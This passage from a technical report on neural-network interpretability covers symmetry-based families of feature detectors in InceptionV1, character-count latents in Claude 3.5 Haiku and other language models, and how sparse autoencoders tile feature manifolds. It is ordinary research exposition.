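| Line | 4 | 8 |
| Square hatching | 8 | 4 |
| Circle | 32 | 1 |

Leaving the image unchanged counts as one of the transformations. An auditor who expected 16 line detectors because there were 16 curve detectors would report eight missing detectors that couldn't exist.

Some early neurons in InceptionV1 respond to one hue on one side of a boundary and the opposite hue on the other, so they vary in both hue and orientation. Swapping the hues has the same effect as turning the boundary by 180°, so a grid of 12 hues and 12 orientations has 144 cells but only 72 distinct features. Half of the grid would look empty even if the family were complete.

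Symmetry implies that the rotated copies of a curve detector should be alike and evenly spread, but not how many there should be. Curves can have any orientation, and 16 rotations is the researcher's choice. About ten curve neurons are enough in InceptionV1 because each responds to a wide range of angles.

It also predicts how the copies should connect to the rest of the network. Olah and colleagues traced the connections between four curve detectors 90° apart and the curve detectors in the previous layer. Earlier detectors with the same orientation excite each one, those with the opposite orientation inhibit it, and the spatial pattern of the weights rotates with the curve. A researcher who finds a candidate to fill a gap can check for the same pattern, rotated to match the candidate's orientation. The wiring would be better evidence than the tuning curve alone, because an SAE trained only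 on activations doesn't use the weights.

Olah and colleagues tested whether these families depend on the details of one network by training another, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. This network learned counterparts of several InceptionV1 families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur direction. It classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it. The result suggests that researchers had identified the families correctly, but it can't show how many copies an ordinary network learns, because the design fixed the number at 16.

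### Finding families automatically

The OpenAI researchers found their families by looking through neurons one at a time, which was laborious. A later paper, Gorton's *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), automates part of this work. A group crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes the network's activations for one image and predicts the activations for that image and all of its rotated and mirrored versions.

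Each latent's learned direction therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one for the image under each transformation in the table. A latent for a horizontal curve predicts how the layer responds when the same curve is vertical. Gorton trained the crosscoder on mixed3b, following the same point in the picture as the image rotated and leaving out points near the edge.

The blocks make it possible to recognise rotated copies. If latent j detects the same thing as latent i at a different angle, reordering j's blocks should make the two directions nearly the same. Gorton tried all 32 reorderings for each pair of latents and kept the highest similarity:

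Sᵢⱼ = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g·dⱼ)

where dᵢ is the learned direction of latent i and g·dⱼ is the direction of latent j after the reordering. On a map based on these similarities, the latents formed clusters that largely matched the families that earlier researchers had proposed by hand. An ordinary SAE trained on the same layer also grouped related features, but the families were harder to separate. Gorton judged this from the maps and did not measure how well each method recovered the known families.

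Comparing the blocks within a single latent shows the feature's symmetry. Gorton did this for three features that ranged from strongly curved to straight. The blocks matched again only after 360° for the curves but after 180° for the line, which agrees with the table. This comparison lets a researcher doing a completeness check work out the expected number of copies from the network's responses instead of from a guess about what the feature is.

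A researcher might be able to find gaps by examining the blocks, without searching for the missing latents. If the network barely responds to curves at some orientation, the block for that rotation should contain unusually small numbers. Gorton compared the blocks by cosine similarity, which ignores magnitude, so the published comparison wouldn't show this. A researcher who only counted latents could miss a gap, because one latent describes the response to all 32 versions of its feature.

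### When the copies shouldn't exist

Upside-down dog heads are rare in photographs and of little use for identifying the dog, so a network has little reason to have dog-head detectors for every orientation. Olah and colleagues found that rotated copies become less prominent in InceptionV1's middle layers, while left-right mirrored pairs become common. For example, the network has detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, and for a person on either side of an animal. The expected family here has two members, and a researcher who plotted all orientations would find a gap covering most of the circle.

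The change can happen within what looks like one family. The layer after mixed3b has a neuron that seems to detect upward-facing curves, with puzzling weaker responses at two other angles. After looking at the photographs that activated it most, the OpenAI team concluded that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle. There are few rotated counterparts to look for, because people seldom photograph cups upside down. An auditor who tested the neuron only with drawn curves would put it in the curve family and look for counterparts at other orientations.

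InceptionV1 has circle detectors of many sizes, but the small ones are mostly in early layers and the large ones in later layers. A search of a single layer would find a few neighbouring sizes and miss the others. The curve detectors are also spread over four consecutive layers, so a complete list for mixed3b would omit those in the other three.

Even for curves, the copies may not be evenly spaced. Curves that face some directions may be rarer in the training images, and the gaps on the radial plot could reflect this, as with the uneven tuning to edges that Henderson and Serences found. If the network has fewer detectors for rare curves, efficient coding implies that the detectors next to a gap should have wider tuning curves than the rest. If their tuning curves are no wider, a missing feature is more likely.

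### Are the missing curves really hidden?

Gorton's explanation for the gaps assumes that the network stores some curves across several neurons, in superposition. That assumption became more doubtful in 2026, and one of the people who questioned it had worked on the original curve detectors.

Cammarata re-examined a standard example of superposition, a car detector whose output seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons, as if the network had stored the car there for later layers to recover. He found that no later neuron uses the combination. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on his essay, he also concluded that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars simply responds to a V shape they share.

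Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with more modern architectural features. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% of those in the new one were easy to interpret. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for different cars. The smaller versions did not pack unrelated features together, as superposition predicts they would.

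The gaps between the curve neurons' preferred orientations might instead mean that the network has room for only a few such neurons and gives each one a wider range of orientations. A curve that falls between two preferred orientations would then excite both neurons, and perhaps a double-curve neuron as well. The SAE could learn a latent for that joint response even though the network has no separate feature for it, much as a researcher can build eight tiles from one sine unit and one cosine unit.

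The two accounts make different predictions about smaller networks. If Cammarata is right, the curve neurons in a smaller network should have wider tuning curves, and the ring should stay more or less closed. If the network relies on superposition, the tuning curves could stay narrow while more of the family disappears from the neurons and appears only among the latents. Cammarata's set of networks would be good for testing these predictions.

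His test for the car example also applies to Gorton's latents. If any neuron in the next layer has weights that match the new latent's direction better than they match the directions of neighbouring latents, the network is using the curve as a feature of its own. If the next layer only uses the neighbouring latents separately, the new latent is a convenient description of their combined activity.

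Work on language models from the same year offers broader but less direct evidence. Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by what they add to a model's output as well as by what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" when it fires for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A double-curve neuron might likewise have a single function that its tuning curve doesn't show. For instance, the next layer might use either curve as evidence for the same shape.

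They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of the neurons involved represent related concepts. Information can therefore be spread across neurons without being hidden in them. Similarly, several curve neurons may together represent a curve in one of the gaps, and a researcher can understand each of those neurons.

The strength of the responses may also matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in the expert layers of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either one role or one that clearly dominated, although some had several. If InceptionV1 also depends mainly on strong responses, two weakly active neighbours are a poor substitute for a curve detector in the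 gap, which makes a hidden feature more plausible. This is only tentative evidence, since the two networks are very different.

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE latents on a grammar task in which Llama 3.1 8B has to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. They ranked the units by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Circuits built from activations inside the MLP block were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the block's output.

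This weakens one common reason for using SAEs, but it doesn't show that the neurons form a complete list of features. The test measures whether a set of units accounts for the model's choice between a singular and a plural verb, so it can't reveal features that play no part in that choice. Using 200 neurons for one grammatical task is also far from one neuron per feature, which is why Arora and colleagues want better ways to group neurons.

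Some recent evidence is less favourable to neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a small pilot in which an automated judge scored sets of images made to show what 100 random neurons and 100 random SAE latents respond to. Only 28% of the neurons passed, and the paper treats SAE latents as the better units to study. Others have also questioned Cammarata's broader claims. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to the same news report, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

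The findings about language models also may not carry over to InceptionV1 because it has no residual stream. Linsefors expects superposition in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons, partly because the stream needs compression more and partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. The neurons in mixed3b both do the computing and pass the results to the next layer, so they may need to compress in a way that MLP neurons don't. If Linsefors is right, the first place to look for missing members of a family in a language model is the residual stream.

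## Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

At least one family of latents in a language model's residual stream has tuning curves much like those of place cells. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found it in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, as reported in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. These latents respond to the number of characters since the start of the line. The researchers noticed two of them on a single prompt and then searched for the rest.

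### Why a language model counts characters

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on such text learns to predict where each line ends. People can see when they are running out of room, but a language model receives only a sequence of numbers, one for each token (a word or part of a word), with no character counts or visible margin.

The main example is a passage wrapped at 50 characters, whose unfinished last line is 42 characters long and ends in "called". The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more characters, counting the space and the full stop, so it doesn't fit and the correct next token is a line break. The word "tin" would have fitted. To get both cases right, the model has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the remaining room with the length of the next word.

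Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually predicted the line breaks correctly.

### From two latents to ten

The latents came from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. Two of those active on "called" seemed to respond to position in the line, one from about 35 to 55 characters and the other from about 45 to 65. To find more, the researchers averaged every latent's activity at each character count in the wrapped text, and found ten whose average changed smoothly and by a large amount. For most character counts, two of the ten are active, one fading as the next grows.

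The search required a variable to plot, but not a theory of how the latents should be spaced. The latents' ranges get wider further along the line, so fewer latents can cover it than extrapolating from the first two would suggest. Those two ranges are 20 characters wide and start 10 apart. An even tiling of 150 characters at that spacing would need about 15 latents, and five would seem to be missing.

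Gurnee and colleagues took longer to find the right variable. They first tried to understand the task without latents, using probes, which are simple readouts trained to predict a chosen quantity from a model's activations. They made little progress, and later realised they had been probing for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position in the line and line width. They hadn't known to separate the two, and hadn't expected the model to represent line width only on the line-break tokens.

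Dozens of latents seemed related to line breaks, but the researchers couldn't tell how they differed by reading the passages that activated them. The differences became clear only when the researchers tested the latents on text with known character counts. A completeness check that relied on written descriptions of the latents would probably have grouped them all together.

### Were ten enough?

The most direct test measured how much of the model's activity the ten latents could rebuild. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150, giving 150 points in a high-dimensional space. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the points. Within those six dimensions, the points form a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. Such a curve, along which activations move as a variable changes, is called a feature manifold. They then rebuilt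 the activations from the ten latents alone and averaged them in the same way. The rebuilt curve followed the original closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

This test could reveal a gap without predicting how many latents there should be. Since only two or three are active at a time, leaving one out should make the rebuilt curve differ from the original where that latent is active. The location of the mismatch would show which counts the missing latent responds to. The researchers don't report trying this, and they give no figure for the remaining error, so it is unclear how small a gap they would have noticed. Averaging could also hide a latent that matters only in some contexts, such as very long lines.

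Two further experiments tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, the researchers set the leading directions of the curve to zero in one early layer. This greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. In the second, they changed the apparent count at the end of the "aluminum" passage. If a is the original activation and μ(n) is the average activation at count n, the new activation was

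a − μ(42) + μ(c)

for a range of values of c. They did this in three neighbouring early layers, and adjusted the previous token to match. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

Both experiments used directions calculated from the average activations, not from the latents. They provide good evidence that the model uses its character count to place line breaks, but little evidence about whether the ten latents are the full set.

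The variable may also differ slightly from the one on the plot. Some of the attention heads involved (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) normally attend to the last line break, but they can also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" passage disrupted the prediction of a line break, whereas most of the other 180 or so two-character strings the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The model may be counting from the last thing that looks like a starting point, which in ordinary prose is nearly always a line break.

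### Wider tuning at larger counts

Gurnee and colleagues compare the widening ranges to number perception in animals, which also gets coarser as numbers grow. They don't establish why the ranges widen in Haiku. Efficient coding would predict the widening if large counts are rarer in the training text, which is likely because only long lines reach their 140th character. Testing this would require knowing the distribution of line lengths in Haiku's training data.

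Another possible reason is that the count gets less reliable as the line gets longer. Haiku's first layer estimates it by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. If each token adds a small independent error, the total error grows as the square root of the number of tokens, so it doubles when the line is four times as long. Narrow tuning would be of little use where the estimate is that uncertain. Probes trained after the second layer had a typical error of 5 characters, so there is certainly some blurring.

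### Why the curve rings

The researchers also trained 150 probes, one for each character count. The probe for 60 characters responds most at 60 and less at neighbouring counts, as expected, but its response rises again at counts further away. A plot of all the probes therefore has faint stripes on either side of the main diagonal. Gurnee's group call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing. The same pattern appears in the directions of the latents: neighbours point in similar directions, latents further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further apart still are slightly similar again.

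Ringing arises when a model squeezes a sharply bent curve into a small number of dimensions. Imagine 150 points around a circle, each represented by a vector that is similar to those of its neighbours and at right angles to the rest. With 150 dimensions this is easy. The similarity between two vectors is then a narrow bump, which is a sum of many waves of different frequencies that cancel out everywhere except near the peak. The best five-dimensional version keeps only a constant and the two slowest waves. For a very narrow bump, the similarity between points an angle θ apart becomes about

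(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/5

This is 1 at θ = 0 and zero at 72°. It then falls to −0.25 at about 104° and rises to 0.2 at 180°, because the slow waves no longer cancel without the faster ones.

Ringing could mislead someone checking coverage. The second rise in a probe's response is a side effect of limited space, but it looks like a second field or extra coverage from another family. Latents are less affected because their activation threshold removes weak responses. The softmax step in the model's attention heads gives similar protection by making weak matches count for very little.

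Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, give a reason to expect such curves for some words. They studied word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words appear near each other. Suppose that for words along some continuum, such as years, this depends only on the distance between them. Then the embeddings follow sine waves along the continuum, and the faster waves produce the ripples. If co-occurrence fades exponentially with distance around a closed loop of length 2, the amplitude of the nth wave is

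aₙ = √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ is the distance over which it fades. For fast waves the amplitude falls roughly as 1/n, so a few slow ones dominate. Character counts are not words, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Haiku's curve also departs from the perfect symmetry that the theory assumes, because large counts are more blurred than small ones. Even so, sine waves explain at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of best-fitting directions.

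### Does the number ten belong to the model?

Gurnee and colleagues compared crosscoder dictionaries of three sizes and found latents with very similar ranges in each, including the widening. This is evidence that the number ten is not just a result of dictionary size. If it were, a larger dictionary should divide the curve more finely. They regard this way of dividing the curve as "in some sense canonical", and suggest that the latents develop from a fixed point at the start of the line.

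This is good evidence that the dictionary's size doesn't explain the tiles, but they could still come from the limit on active latents, which applied to all three dictionaries. The model stores most of the count in about six dimensions, so ten separate features aren't obviously necessary. A dictionary trained with a different method would better test whether the tiles come from the model itself.

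The number also depends on what counts as a member. Gurnee's group found three latents that respond at about 20 to 45 characters. One is active at any line width, another prefers wide lines, and the third prefers positions close to the end of the line. Plotted against character count alone, they look like three copies of one tile. The excess overlap comes from a second variable, as it does with the type 5 cells in the retina.

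The dictionary has real gaps in a related family of first-layer latents. These latents respond to short, medium or long tokens, but none of them respond to certain common tokens. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that these common tokens have their own latents, which carry length along with everything else about the token. If so, the model still represents the length of those tokens.

### Attention heads that cover for one another

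The closest thing to a successful prediction of missing units involved a different part of the mechanism, the attention heads that detect the end of a line. These heads compare the current character count with the line width and respond when the count is slightly smaller. After finding one of these boundary heads, the researchers correctly predicted that there must be others.

The prediction came from a limitation of the first head, whose output varies almost entirely along one direction and is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. The model must distinguish these cases, since a ten-letter word fits only in the second. The researchers could infer from this that something was missing, but not how many heads to expect. They found two more heads in the same layer that respond most at other distances. The sum of the three outputs follows a two-dimensional curve on which the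 values for characters remaining are evenly spaced. Other layers have similar sets, usually of about three heads.

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found another set of three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences with a fixed number of words, and measured how strongly each head in one layer responded to the requested length. One head responded most in the early part of the sentence, one from the middle and one near the end. The same heads track the length of strings of random characters and DNA sequences, where the model has to infer the target length from earlier examples. Target lengths and current positions lie on matching curves, as in Haiku. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not a fully independent replication, but the model and tasks are different.

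### Do other models have the same family?

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) repeated much of the original work using open-weight models. They wrapped 1,000 documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, how well a probe could read the character count (measured by R², where 1 is perfect), and how much of the variance in the average activations lay in three directions.

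| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% (all sizes) | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The curve therefore appears in several model families. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the largest GPT-2 did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. The two Pythia models show that a readable count isn't enough for good performance.

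Sinii and Balagansky then picked the 20 SAE latents that varied most with position in each of three models. The peaks were spread over almost the whole line in all three, including GPT-2, which can barely do the task and whose tuning curves were messier and more concentrated at the ends of the line. The spread of the peaks is therefore a poor measure of completeness. Comparing the curve with its projection onto the directions of the selected latents was more informative, since the two nearly coincided for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B but not for GPT-2. This is still an easier test to pass than Gurnee's, because it checks only whether the latents' directions could describe the curve, not whether their actual activations do.

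Using a single width is also a problem because, if every line is 150 characters wide, a latent that responds at 140 characters may be tracking either the count or the ten characters that remain. Gurnee's range of widths can distinguish these two possibilities.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B uses its character-count curve. Removing the three main directions in layer 5 raised the typical error in placing a line break from 7.6 to 22.5 characters for lines 150 characters wide, while removing three random directions had no effect. They also trained the model to bring its activations closer to a perfect helix, without training it on line breaks. Averaged over all widths, its error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9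 at best. Much of the benefit therefore came from changes outside the helix, which a researcher studying only the helix would have missed.

The results also show the danger of extending a regular pattern beyond the tested range. For counts from 20 to 150, a perfect helix accounted for 69% of the variance in the plotted activations. With counts up to 300 included, the figure dropped to 18% because the curve doesn't make a second turn.

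### Brackets, tables and the size of numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar families for other ordered quantities in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. For each quantity, they trained probes and counted the directions needed to capture 90% of the variance in the average activations. In the two Gemma models, they also examined the 20 SAE latents that varied most with the quantity. They called a latent selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its activity only rose or only fell as the quantity increased.

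| Quantity | Probe score | Directions needed | Selective latents (2B, 9B) | Monotonic latents (2B, 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth, 0–10 | 0.53–0.57 | 1 | 15, 9 | 4, 5 |
| Table column, 0–8 | 0.98–1.00 | 1 | not given | not given |
| Indentation, 0–5 | 0.94–0.95 | 2–3 | 7, 8 | 4, 4 |
| Table row, 0–14 | 0.75–0.82 | 1–4 | 8, 10 | 2, 1 |
| Number size, 0–8 | 0.54–0.69 | 4–5 | 12, 10 | 0, 0 |

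The scores are accuracies on new examples, except for number size, where they are R². Number size here means the power of ten, so 300 and 900 both count as 2.

Bassi and Tomar conclude that bracket depth has a clean tiling, but their data leave room for doubt. The average activations at depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and most of the variation is between depth 0 and the rest. One direction can therefore hold 90% of the variance even if the model barely distinguishes a depth of 4 from a depth of 7. The probes were almost perfect on their training examples but right only about half the time on new ones. The count of selective latents doesn't measure coverage either, since all 15 could peak at the same depth. For indentation and table rows, the latents were mostly selective for the first value.

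The expected tiling clearly failed to appear for number size. Many latents were selective, but their tuning curves were erratic and their average activations followed no clear order. This disorder matters more than the absence of monotonic latents, because even in an ideal tiling only the latents at the two ends would be monotonic. Replacing the three main directions with those from a number of a different size still ruined the probe's predictions, so the models do represent number size, but not with an orderly family of latents.

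The power of ten may be the wrong variable, as were the first quantities that Gurnee's group probed for. Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers using waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10, according to work that Todd and colleagues build on. Features like these would look erratic on a plot of powers of ten. Bassi and Tomar's experiments don't address whether Gemma-2 and Qwen3 represent the numbers in ordinary text this way.

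### When to expect a tiling

Bassi and Tomar propose that clean families appear when a model can work out the quantity from the current token alone. Character count is a counterexample, because it has the clearest family of all but depends on every token since the last line break. Bracket depth and table column don't fit the proposal well either, because the same bracket can occur at any depth and the same separator in any column.

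How the model uses a quantity seems a better guide to whether latents will tile its range. To place line breaks, Haiku must distinguish nearby character counts across a long range. If it stored the count along a single direction, it would need either tiny steps between neighbouring counts or enormous activations at large ones. A curve through several dimensions avoids both problems, and a dictionary that allows only a few active latents would then tend to divide the curve into overlapping stretches. Shorter ranges require less curvature. Late in Haiku, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie on only moderately curved paths when each runs from 1 to 15. With just six levels of indentation, there might be only a latent for zero and a few broad ones.

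It also helps if equal steps along the variable mean roughly the same thing everywhere, as Karkada's theory assumes. One more character takes up the same amount of room anywhere in a line. Numbers in ordinary text are less uniform because 1999 may be a year, a price or part of a telephone number, and its size matters differently in each.

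## Years and weekdays in Llama 3.1 8B

The ten character-count latents divide the line into neat stretches, but this division could come from either Claude 3.5 Haiku or the dictionary that researchers trained on it. If it comes from the dictionary, a gap between stretches is weak evidence about what the model represents.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of SAE on the same Llama 3.1 8B activations to see what changed. The curves in the activations looked much the same through every SAE, but the latents that divided them up differed.

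### Digits, decades and days

Bhalla and colleagues recorded activations from the 4,096-dimensional residual stream at layer 19 while the model processed sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as a year, a temperature or a day of the week. The activations for years lay along a helix, and those for days formed a circle. The model seems to use these shapes, because when the researchers shifted an activation step by step from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions about the day also changed smoothly.

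They then trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens of text. A standard SAE has a penalty on total activity, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents for each token. The other three (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) are variations on these two. Each SAE had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and the main analysis used only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

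Most of the SAEs learned some latents that follow a year's final digit and others that follow its decade. A latent for years ending in 7, for example, would respond to 1987, 1997 and 2007. Its tuning curve has a peak every ten years, which an auditor who expected one peak per latent might mistake for noise. Plotting the final digit and the decade separately makes more sense. Ten digit latents and 20 decade latents would be enough to identify every year in a span of 200, whereas a tiling with one latent per year would need 200. If one digit latent were missing, coverage would drop at every tenth year, 20 in all, but a plot of final digits would show a single gap.

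Bhalla and colleagues took points in the three-dimensional space around the weekday circle, ran each one through an SAE, and coloured it according to the latent that responded most. Different latents covered different days. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while standard SAEs divided it along straight lines.

The researchers also looked for matches between the latents of different SAEs. The latents' directions matched poorly, and their activity on random text matched only slightly better. On activations from a single curve, though, the SAEs' overall patterns of activity matched closely. This is good evidence that the curves belong to the model and that the exact tiles depend on the SAE. The many ways to divide one curve may explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents.

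### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a curve. In compact capture, a small, fixed group of latents represents all of it. Suppose the curve lies in k dimensions. The SAE captures it with precision ε if there is a set S of at most k latents such that

‖h − Σ zᵢ(h)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every point h on the curve

where the sum runs over the latents in S. A circle lies in two dimensions, so two latents should be enough, one following the cosine of the angle and the other the sine. A complete description of the circle then contains no tiling at all.

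The paper also gives conditions that guarantee capture. The dictionary must contain k directions that span the curve's space, the SAE must reconstruct the curve accurately, and the cosine between any two dictionary directions must be below 1/(2k − 1) in absolute value. That limit is 1/3 for a circle but only 1/11 for a curve that needs six dimensions. The guarantee applies to an ideal procedure that searches for the right latents, whereas a real SAE must choose them in one quick step.

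In real SAEs, activations also can't be negative, so two latents can reconstruct only points in the wedge between their directions. They can't reconstruct a circle around the origin unless a constant offset moves the circle into that wedge.

In shattering, each latent responds to its own short stretch of the curve, and only one or a few latents are active at any point. A coverage plot is designed to check this kind of tiling. The number of latents depends on the length of the curve relative to each stretch, and has little to do with k.

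Dilution is a messier form of tiling. Several overlapping latents respond at every point, but no group of k latents accounts for the whole curve. The total number of latents is often about ten times k.

Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on data with known structure. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed every shape in its own randomly chosen directions in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

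SAEs with the fewest active latents used the same latents for unrelated shapes. Capture was best at about four active latents, and larger numbers led to dilution. The definition suggests a number higher than four, because the shapes need about 2.6 dimensions on average and capturing four shapes at once should take ten or eleven active latents. Even the best SAE therefore probably captured the shapes only in part.

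In Llama, the researchers chose latents one at a time, each time adding the one that explained the most remaining variance in a curve. On average, accuracy kept improving well after the latents outnumbered the dimensions. They concluded that current SAEs dilute these curves, even though many individual tuning curves look like tiles.

The three cases call for different checks:

| How the SAE represents the curve | Effect of a missing latent | Useful check |
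|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | The rebuilt curve loses a dimension | Try to rebuild the whole curve from k latents |
| Shattering | One stretch has no response | Plot coverage and look for gaps |
| Dilution | The rebuilt curve gets slightly worse in one stretch | Compare the rebuilt curve with the original at each value |

If two latents capture a circle as a cosine and a sine, then without the sine, the cosine latent responds equally to any angle and its negative, such as 30° and −30°. The loss affects the whole circle, so it leaves no local gap. With dilution, a coverage plot can also miss the loss because other latents still respond in the same place.

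### Why sparse codes tile

Sengupta, Pehlevan and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold-tiling Localized Receptive Fields are Optimal in Similarity-preserving Neural Networks*, explain why tiles appear so readily. They studied networks that give similar responses to similar inputs. If x and x′ are two inputs and y and y′ are the network's responses to them, the network maximises

Σ (x·x′ − κ)(y·y′)

summed over all pairs of inputs. Here κ is a similarity threshold. The length of each response vector is limited, and no unit's response can be negative.

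Overlap between the responses to two inputs raises the total when the inputs are more similar than κ and lowers it when they are less similar, so the best overlap for less similar inputs is zero. Because responses can't be negative, the overlap is zero only if no unit responds to both inputs. A unit that responds to one input should therefore not respond to very different inputs, which confines its response to one part of the stimulus space.

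For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the solution is

u(θ) = A max(0, cos(θ − φ) − cos ψ)

where φ is the unit's preferred angle, ψ is how far its response extends to either side, and A sets its height. The threshold κ determines ψ. Setting ψ to 90° gives the curves of the eight-unit example at the start of this report. If responses can be negative, a closely related objective has no need for tiles, because it is enough to project the inputs onto their main directions. On a circle, this gives a cosine and a sine. The rule against negative responses is what makes the difference.

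In simulations, Sengupta and colleagues found that such networks also tile spheres, irregular closed curves and photographs of a teapot from different angles. The networks still tiled unevenly sampled inputs, unless the inputs were so clustered that each unit covered one cluster. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) reports that a network that learns from one input at a time tiles rings and irregular shapes. In *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019), a network of the same kind tiled two spiral arcs, and no tile covered parts of both.

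SAEs are trained for a different objective, to rebuild their input with little activity. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, tested whether this also leads to tiling. They trained standard SAEs on points from a circle in two dimensions. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. The loss fell slightly as the number of latents grew, and could keep falling until there were dozens.

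The penalty on activity explains the improvement. A point that lies exactly in a latent's direction needs a total activation of 1. A point between two latents needs more, because their directions differ and their contributions partly cancel. If neighbouring directions are an angle δ apart, in radians, rebuilding the circle exactly takes an average total activation of

tan(δ/2)/(δ/2)

The activity is 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.006 with 24. Adding latents always reduces activity, but the reductions soon become tiny. The data in this experiment had only two coordinates and no tiles, so the tiles came entirely from the SAE.

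### How tiling can crowd out rare features

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so any it uses to tile a common variable more finely aren't available for anything else. Michaud and colleagues adapted a model by Ari Brill to work out how an SAE should divide N latents among features to minimize loss.

If every feature is a single direction, one latent is enough for each, and N latents find the N most common features. The answer changes if features are curves that keep benefiting from more latents. Number the features from most to least common, and suppose that feature i occurs with probability pᵢ, proportional to i^−(1+α). If nᵢ latents cover it, the loss when it occurs is nᵢ^−β. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that extra latents reduce the loss only slowly. The SAE must minimise

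Σ pᵢ nᵢ^−β, with Σ nᵢ = N

At the best division, one more latent must bring the same benefit wherever it goes. For feature i the benefit is βpᵢnᵢ^−(1+β), so

nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

Let D be the number of features that get at least one latent. The rarest of these gets about one, so nᵢ ≈ (D/i)^γ. Adding up the latents gives

N ≈ D^γ (1 + 2^−γ + 3^−γ + … + D^−γ)

If β is below α, then γ is greater than 1 and the sum in brackets approaches a constant as D grows. N is then proportional to D^γ, so

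D ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

If β is above α, the sum grows as D^(1−γ) and D is proportional to N, so the number of features found grows at a steady rate as the dictionary gets larger.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so ten times as many latents recover about five times as many features. The share of latents that recover a new feature falls as the dictionary grows.

Even one curve can have a large effect. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most common feature was a curve and every other feature needed just one latent. They set α to 0.5 and made β much smaller. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million or so latents went to the curve. The calculation above gives a similar answer. The SAE should stop adding features when the next one would bring no more benefit than another latent on the curve:

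D^−1.5 = βn^−(1+β)

With β = 0.05 and n = 97 million, D is about 2.9 million.

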